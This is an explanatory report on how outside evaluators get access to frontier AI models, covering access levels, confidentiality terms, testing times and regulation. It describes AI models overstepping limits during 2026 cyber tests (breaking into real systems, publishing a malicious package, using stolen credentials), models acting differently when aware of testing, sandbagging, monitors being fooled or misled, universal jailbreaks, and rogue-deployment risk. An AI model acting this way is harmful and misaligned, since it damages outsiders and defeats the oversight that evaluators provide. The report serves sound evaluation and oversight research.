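Evaluators do not always need full access. Even with limited access, an evaluator who sees a model write a working exploit knows that it can do so. To conclude that a model cannot write one, evaluators need much more, including a version without safeguards, permission to fine-tune it and enough time to use both. Access to activations has so far added less to capability tests than permission to fine-tune, although it can help show whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

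A developer can grant each part of "full access" separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time. The computing budget also matters, because rate limits can stop an evaluator from running enough attempts to get a reliable result.

### What each part makes possible

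Besides offering a helpful-only version, a developer may let an evaluator switch off the finished model's filters. Any remaining refusals must then come from the model's training or its system prompt. Evaluators can also use checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to see when an ability or habit appeared. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention tests grew over the later stages of its training.

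Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that outsiders could check whether the tested and sold versions match without learning anything else about the model.

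Under grey-box access, an evaluator may see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model picks the right letter on a multiple-choice question with probability p. An evaluator who can only collect n answers estimates p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 5 percentage points when p is 0.5 and n is 100. With token probabilities, the evaluator can read p from a single run. The saving is greatest for rare answers. An evaluator would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries. If the model reasons before it answers, p depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator still needs several runs.

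White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to an input, activation or weight would change the output. Evaluators can use them to search for failures systematically. In a latent-space attack, they use gradients to find a small change to the model's activations that produces a forbidden behaviour. This can expose a failure that only a very unusual prompt would trigger. The attack may also find a change that no real prompt could produce, so evaluators have to investigate further before they call the result a danger.

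Researchers disagree about which level of access fine-tuning counts as. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the evaluator also chooses the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. A request for "white-box access" can therefore mean different things.

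Information about the model makes the other kinds of access more useful. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning, so an evaluator who can fine-tune but lacks those settings may waste most of a short test. Knowing what is in the training data helps evaluators interpret a success. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, which is less impressive given that the training data may have contained many TikZ animals.

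Internal documents also let an outsider check a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR drew on some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. It could not have tested the argument in this way by querying the model.

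Time limits what evaluators can do with the rest of their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can usually run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but cannot design new tests, build a harness or rerun failed tests. Longer access puts more burden on the developer, and the model may change in the meantime, so the released version may differ from the one tested.

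### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as unusual jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Evaluators can find failures by querying a model, but they cannot rule them out with a finite number of queries unless they make further assumptions.

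Access to a model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence from queries. Casper and colleagues imagine an evaluator who suspects that a model flatters users by matching their politics. The evaluator could collect many conversations and find no flattery, but with access to the model's activations, they could also test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to users' politics.

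This evidence is weaker than proof because such a classifier, like other probes, can miss things. Evaluators with only black-box access can also use some white-box methods by applying them to an open model first. Researchers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using gradients to build the attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, rejected the paper's criticisms in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she can see how a system treated actual people without having to invent inputs. She agrees that a black-box audit cannot find the faulty component, but she thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict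 of interest. She does not care about a system's underlying reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

O'Neil's argument is persuasive for the systems she describes, because an auditor with complete records of how a system treated patients can measure the harm directly. But an unreleased model has no such records, and an auditor could learn little from later records about an attack that nobody had yet tried. Her argument also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen put software in some of its cars that detected the official emissions test and changed how the engine ran, so those cars consistently passed.

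*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because this access provides concrete evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more.

### What black-box access can and cannot support

Black-box access is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the evaluator has ruled out cheating and leaked answers. It is also enough to estimate how often a product succeeds on a defined set of ordinary tasks, and to show that a safeguard fails, which takes only one successful jailbreak.

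It can also support a limited claim that a model can't do something, if skilled testers stand in for attackers and those attackers will use the same version through the same interface. The evaluator's access then has to match whatever an attacker could get. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access wherever users can fine-tune the model. If the model's weights might leak, evaluators also need a version without safeguards.

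Evaluators with only black-box access cannot establish that the underlying model lacks an ability, because they cannot fine-tune it, and fine-tuning is the best remedy for both weak prompts and sandbagging. White-box access gives evaluators more ways to find a hidden ability, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that the model lacks it, though still not proof.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels, which they think match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's AI Code of Practice.

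| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, control of sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt, tools, dual-use topics in the training data, statements about internal results, how the filters work | Settings used when the model runs, detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
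| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suffice | A minor update, or a new model that poses low risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or reliable privacy tools |

AL1 offers much more than an ordinary subscription, although Charnock and colleagues call it black-box access. They think developers could provide AL2 today, because technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with its risks. Their evidence for AL3 comes from research on open models.

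The levels are useful for describing access but less reliable for deciding how much to give. A developer has to choose a level before the evaluation, but the evaluation is partly meant to measure how much the model's capability has increased. A model with a hidden dangerous ability would look like a minor update and receive AL1, which excludes fine-tuning, the best method for finding that ability. It would be safer to base the level on the claim the developer wants to make. A developer who wants to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability should offer at least AL2, even if early benchmarks show little change.

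In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would make access proportional to the scope of the audit and to the confidence it is meant to give, which they divide into four assurance levels. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

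The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, thinks the depth of an assessment should depend on the risk and the assessor's task. An assessor who only checks the developer's methods may need documents and perhaps a model to repeat some tests on, while one who brings new methods typically needs more hands-on access. For models far from a danger threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check may be enough. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights.

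Giving evaluators deeper access only when a model is close to a capability threshold saves scarce experts for the models that most need them and limits what can leak. But if the developer decides how close a model is, outside checks will be shallowest when the developer is wrongly confident that the model is far from the threshold.

### Apollo's case for activations

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, argues that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo also asks for access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and model versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can steer a model to make it less likely to recognise a test, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do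 the same.

The argument for deeper access rests on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Apollo's experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo needed permission to edit the model's reasoning to run this experiment. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, unspoken awareness (6.5%) was about eight times as common as awareness the model put into words (0.8%), so an evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of it.

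Apollo would benefit from this access, but the evidence supports its request to have it for tests of deception and other tendencies. The case is weaker for capability tests. In AISI's auditing game, activations were not enough to convince the testers that Cedar was sandbagging, but training was. An evaluator who has to choose between activations and fine-tuning for a capability test should usually choose fine-tuning.

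### What deeper access can cost

Developers worry that evaluators could steal or reconstruct the weights. An evaluator doesn't need a copy to learn a good deal about them. A typical step inside a language model multiplies a list of d numbers, x, by a table of weights, W:

y = Wx.

An evaluator who sees x and y for d independent inputs can solve for W exactly. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing products of weights and activations may allow this sort of reconstruction, although sharing a small part of the weights themselves would probably be safe.

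In the last step, y is the list of scores for every possible next token. An evaluator who sees only these scores cannot solve for W, but the scores for different prompts vary in only d independent directions, so counting those directions reveals d, the width of the model. Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that extracts this kind of information, but they think legal agreements could plausibly deal with the risk.

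An evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, or leak notes on how to get past the safeguards. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues note, however, that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on such knowledge, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Every arrangement also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the parties don't have to negotiate afresh each time.

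### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, models running without their usual safeguards harmed outsiders during tests. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

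The tests were hacking challenges in environments supplied by the security company Irregular. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, but the models were not helpful-only versions. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access.

In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

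Claude Mythos 5 caused the second incident. It found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and while looking for one it tried to get money for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

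In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Out-Law News reports that AISI had disabled some safeguards to test the models' maximum capabilities, had deliberately given them internet access, and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there.

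Anthropic at first considered its three incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning the models from points in the transcripts and editing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the edits made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also found that the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since the model continued in most reruns.

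The correction illustrates what deeper access adds. Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from reading the chain of thought, and corrected it mainly by editing and rerunning the transcripts. Activations gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state.

The incidents also suggest that risk does not always rise steadily with depth of access. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access keeps strong security guarantees, and they place model versions without safeguards in AL1. But the models did this damage through ordinary inputs and outputs, and no evaluator read activations or handled weights. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked that model's three main incidents, but they were off, so containment depended on the test environment.

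Detection was also slow. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had reported, from April, went unnoticed for about three months. Later, in August, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The rules Anthropic set for evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies these conditions to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test has to run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator should verify that it is sealed before each evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether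 they can reliably detect and halt a model that acts outside the test's limits.

Before the test, evaluators should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because if it can't, the model tends to look for a solution elsewhere. The prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the statement of fact is false and may persuade the model that real systems are simulated.

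During the test, an automated monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that breaks the rules and alert a person. Evaluators therefore need access to the model's reasoning to run the test safely as well as to interpret the result. But the reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried a set of monitors that review transcripts after the fact, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

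Evaluators need containment even with newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the outside testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When several developers rely on one tester, a weakness in its test environments can affect all of them. Developers therefore have good reason to watch their evaluators more closely, but closer monitoring makes it harder for evaluators to keep their tests private.

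### What each side needs to keep private

Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same for the evaluator's secrets and the owner's requirements. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need activations or details of the training data, which the owner considers trade secrets. The owner may need assurance that the evaluator is following the rules, and the simplest way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

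Evaluators sometimes need to keep their tests secret. ARC Prize at first refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for fear of exposing its questions. A developer who knows the method or the scoring can also tune a model to the test, and some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous to reveal. An evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers has to trust the developer's promise not to keep them, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders can verify such promises.

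After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give much of this help by providing more access and information, without seeing the evaluators' tests. Evaluators might then have to rediscover things the developer already knew, but they would be more independent.

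### What the remedies leave exposed

A developer can build an interface that lets evaluators run white-box methods on its servers without copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The interface has to block combinations of requests that would allow someone to reconstruct the model, and researchers have not settled how to do this without blocking useful work. In one design, evaluators develop their code on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. This protects the weights, but the developer sees every test because it has to approve the code.

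On-site work lets evaluators use the model more freely, with direct access in a secure room. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considers this the best option for security but expects governments to resist foreign inspectors, since no international body has the authority to send them. Voluntary visits are already possible. Evaluators will still remember what they saw after they leave, and their questions run on the developer's machines.

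Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer in which code and data stay hidden even from the machine's operator. In principle, they could protect both the developer and the evaluator. Tlaie and Farrell considered them the most promising technical option for keeping inputs private, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of weights. Well-resourced attackers might also infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. One early demonstration could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Computing on encrypted data would hide even more, but Tlaie and Farrell considered it far from ready for modern language models.

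Confidentiality agreements are the easiest remedy to adopt. They can limit who sees a document, set penalties and rule out conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site. Confidentiality agreements deter leaks but can't undo them, and a strict one may stop an evaluator from warning the public. Tlaie and Farrell therefore insist that confidentiality should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

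Bucknall and colleagues also propose a neutral intermediary that would see the whole evaluation and tell the developer and the evaluator only what each needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would hold both sides' secrets. A government institute is an obvious candidate, but AISI's incident shows that such an institute would need the same containment as any other tester.

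## What access do evaluators get in practice, and on what terms?

Most outside evaluators can query a near-final model for three days to three weeks before its release. Some also receive a version with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning or answers to written questions. METR received far more access in 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. Almost all of this access is voluntary, and developers usually keep some control over what evaluators publish.

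### What each evaluator received

Government institutes have had unusually full access to safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They could test models at every level of protection, from no safeguards to the full set, as well as helpful-only versions and early prototypes of the classifiers. Anthropic also gave them documents on how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. They could see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to getting through. One attack they found, a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests), led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

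OpenAI gave both institutes a version of GPT-5.5 that refused less often. It also gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests for testing the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked across the set. AISI's access to models' reasoning has varied. Its alignment testers did not have GPT-5's raw reasoning, although OpenAI had begun sharing that model's reasoning traces with METR and Apollo Research. By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI could report what the model wrote in its reasoning.

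Apollo needs reasoning traces more than most evaluators do, because it tests for deception. It had access to them for a near-final version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Apollo two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026, and launched the model on 5 February. Apollo wanted to run further experiments before making a formal assessment, and did not give one.

| Evaluator | Developer and model | What the evaluator received |
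|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unprotected, partly protected and helpful-only versions; classifier scores; internal documents |
| UK AISI and CAISI | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A version that refused less often |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | A near-final version with reasoning traces |
| Apollo Research | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Two early checkpoints |
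| METR | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | The final model and a "railfree" version; raw chain of thought; harness guide; answers to a questionnaire |
| METR | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model with visible reasoning; 212 benchmark scores; answers to a questionnaire; a staff interview |

None of these descriptions mentions permission to fine-tune a model, the method that has worked best at recovering hidden ability in experiments.

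### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside testers can get extensive access and support before a release, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR could query the final model and the "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails, and read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness, updated its answers to an earlier risk questionnaire, and told METR about incidents inside the company.

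This package addressed several common causes of misleading scores. The railfree version made refusals less of a problem, and the guide made a badly configured harness less likely. The access was still close to AL1, the lowest of the three levels proposed for external evaluators. METR could not produce a robust estimate because the result depended so heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

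METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR considers such a check very reasonable and writes that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns that "this evaluation shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

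Readers have to rely on METR's assurance that OpenAI did not use its right of approval to soften the findings, and the post containing that assurance also needed OpenAI's approval. The assurance is some evidence, since METR has a reputation to protect and could have refused to publish, but it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had no such right. METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

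The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show how far this control can extend. One defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released to the public, along with anything the evaluator created or discovered by using it. The evaluator needs written approval to publish any of this. Developers normally never release a version without safeguards, so results from it would stay confidential after the ordinary model launched, even though they are the most informative about the underlying capability. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is a long time when a developer may release several models in a few months.

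### One report on four developers

METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public report.

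The report examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) attributes this upper bound on risk to the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access. METR stated the bound without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Such a bound depends on facts about monitoring and internal use that evaluators could not have learned by querying the models.

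None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and METR made small corrections in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. A month later, however, OpenAI still required approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

METR also writes that "this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and nobody outside would have learned that it had taken part. There is no sign that any company withdrew, but this does not show that none did.

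A right to withdraw before publication could distort the results of a larger scheme. Suppose ten companies join, evaluators find serious problems at three of them, and two of those three withdraw. The published report would cover eight companies and describe problems at one, so even if every statement in it were true, readers would see a rate of 12.5% instead of 30%.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that several interesting supporting details were removed without any note. This is a much weaker safeguard than requiring every redaction to be marked.

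METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report gives little indication of which of the four monitors its agents best.

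### METR inside Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic grew in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents, and disabled or fooled some of them with modest effort. For a review in May, METR drew on some of the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report. That report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used models. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring systems, in work published in October.

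The largest project ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes a team of six with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also states that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

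Anthropic could, however, redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

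A reader can still see part of the reasoning. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can dispute these choices, but it is much harder for them to examine METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

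The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Because experts could interpret the same data differently, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, whereas honesty would have been enough if the evidence had been clear. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for safety standards to rest on opaque judgement, since there are no settled methods for outsiders to trust.

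Still, the redaction right does not seem to have given Anthropic control over METR's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was based on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing such a conclusion if it depended on non-public evidence.

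METR also assessed one model under two different arrangements. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had ordinary API access to an early snapshot and some information from Anthropic. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on one coding competition task, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this assessment, and METR signed off on the final text. METR refers readers to the November assessment for its broader view. That assessment covers the same snapshot and draws on far more internal information.

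### Money, access and silence

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, and in August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates. Other evaluators take payment from developers. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

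Evaluators depend even more on developers for access, which money cannot replace. If a developer stops cooperating, an evaluator can still test the public product but loses access to the unreleased model, the version without safeguards and the internal records. This dependence can affect an evaluator's choices even without an explicit threat, as METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows.

Confidentiality rules also limit what evaluators say informally. METR assigns a codename to each unreleased model and lets only the researchers working on that model see its outputs. Staff may use only public information when commenting on developers. In its policy, METR warns them that even confirming that it does not have access to something can reveal a secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR's silence about a model means that it has seen nothing worrying, has no access or cannot talk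 about what it has found.

### How long evaluators get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Published testing times are usually much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles many of them up to April 2026. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table adds later figures from METR and Apollo.

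| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
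| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | Three days |

None of these evaluators reported testing for the Code's figure of 20 business days. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received the first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September, a week before launch, and Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice". AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6.

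Many developers and evaluators do not publish testing times, so the list is incomplete and may not be representative. Some figures count the days an evaluator had access, while others count the days it spent working. A team may also receive a new checkpoint halfway through and have to start again.

Shorter access periods limit what evaluators can attempt. Running METR's full set of software tasks alone takes at least one or two weeks. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary.

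Developers could ease this pressure by separating some assessments from product launches. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report as a periodic review of each company, and tentatively plans another in late 2026. Its project at Anthropic lasted more than 50 business days. Periodic reviews can also cover a model that a company uses internally for months before selling it, which a test in the last week before launch cannot do. They are less useful to a customer or regulator who needs a result for a particular model at launch.

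### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own tests. They can go without independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

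The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify whether an evaluator should be able to fine-tune the model or read its activations. A ten-day test is not necessarily a breach, because the 20 business days are guidance for most cases and the company's own staff or another evaluator may have had longer with the same model.

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, including API access or source code, to conduct its own evaluation, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. These experts would not depend on the developer's goodwill. METR already has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control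 risks, but the contract is for technical assistance and gives METR no right to inspect a company.

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. It too gives a figure of 20 business days, which it describes as often necessary for substantially novel systems. AEF-1 has no legal force, but evaluators can use it to show readers which conditions a developer met and to support a request for more time when a developer offers three days.

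American rules focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law gives evaluators a right to a particular model version, a minimum testing time or freedom to publish.

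At the federal level, CAISI's work with Anthropic has been voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic cited the pledge when it announced METR's new access. A public pledge makes it more awkward for a company to refuse outside evaluation altogether, but the company can still negotiate the terms.

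### Why developers limit access

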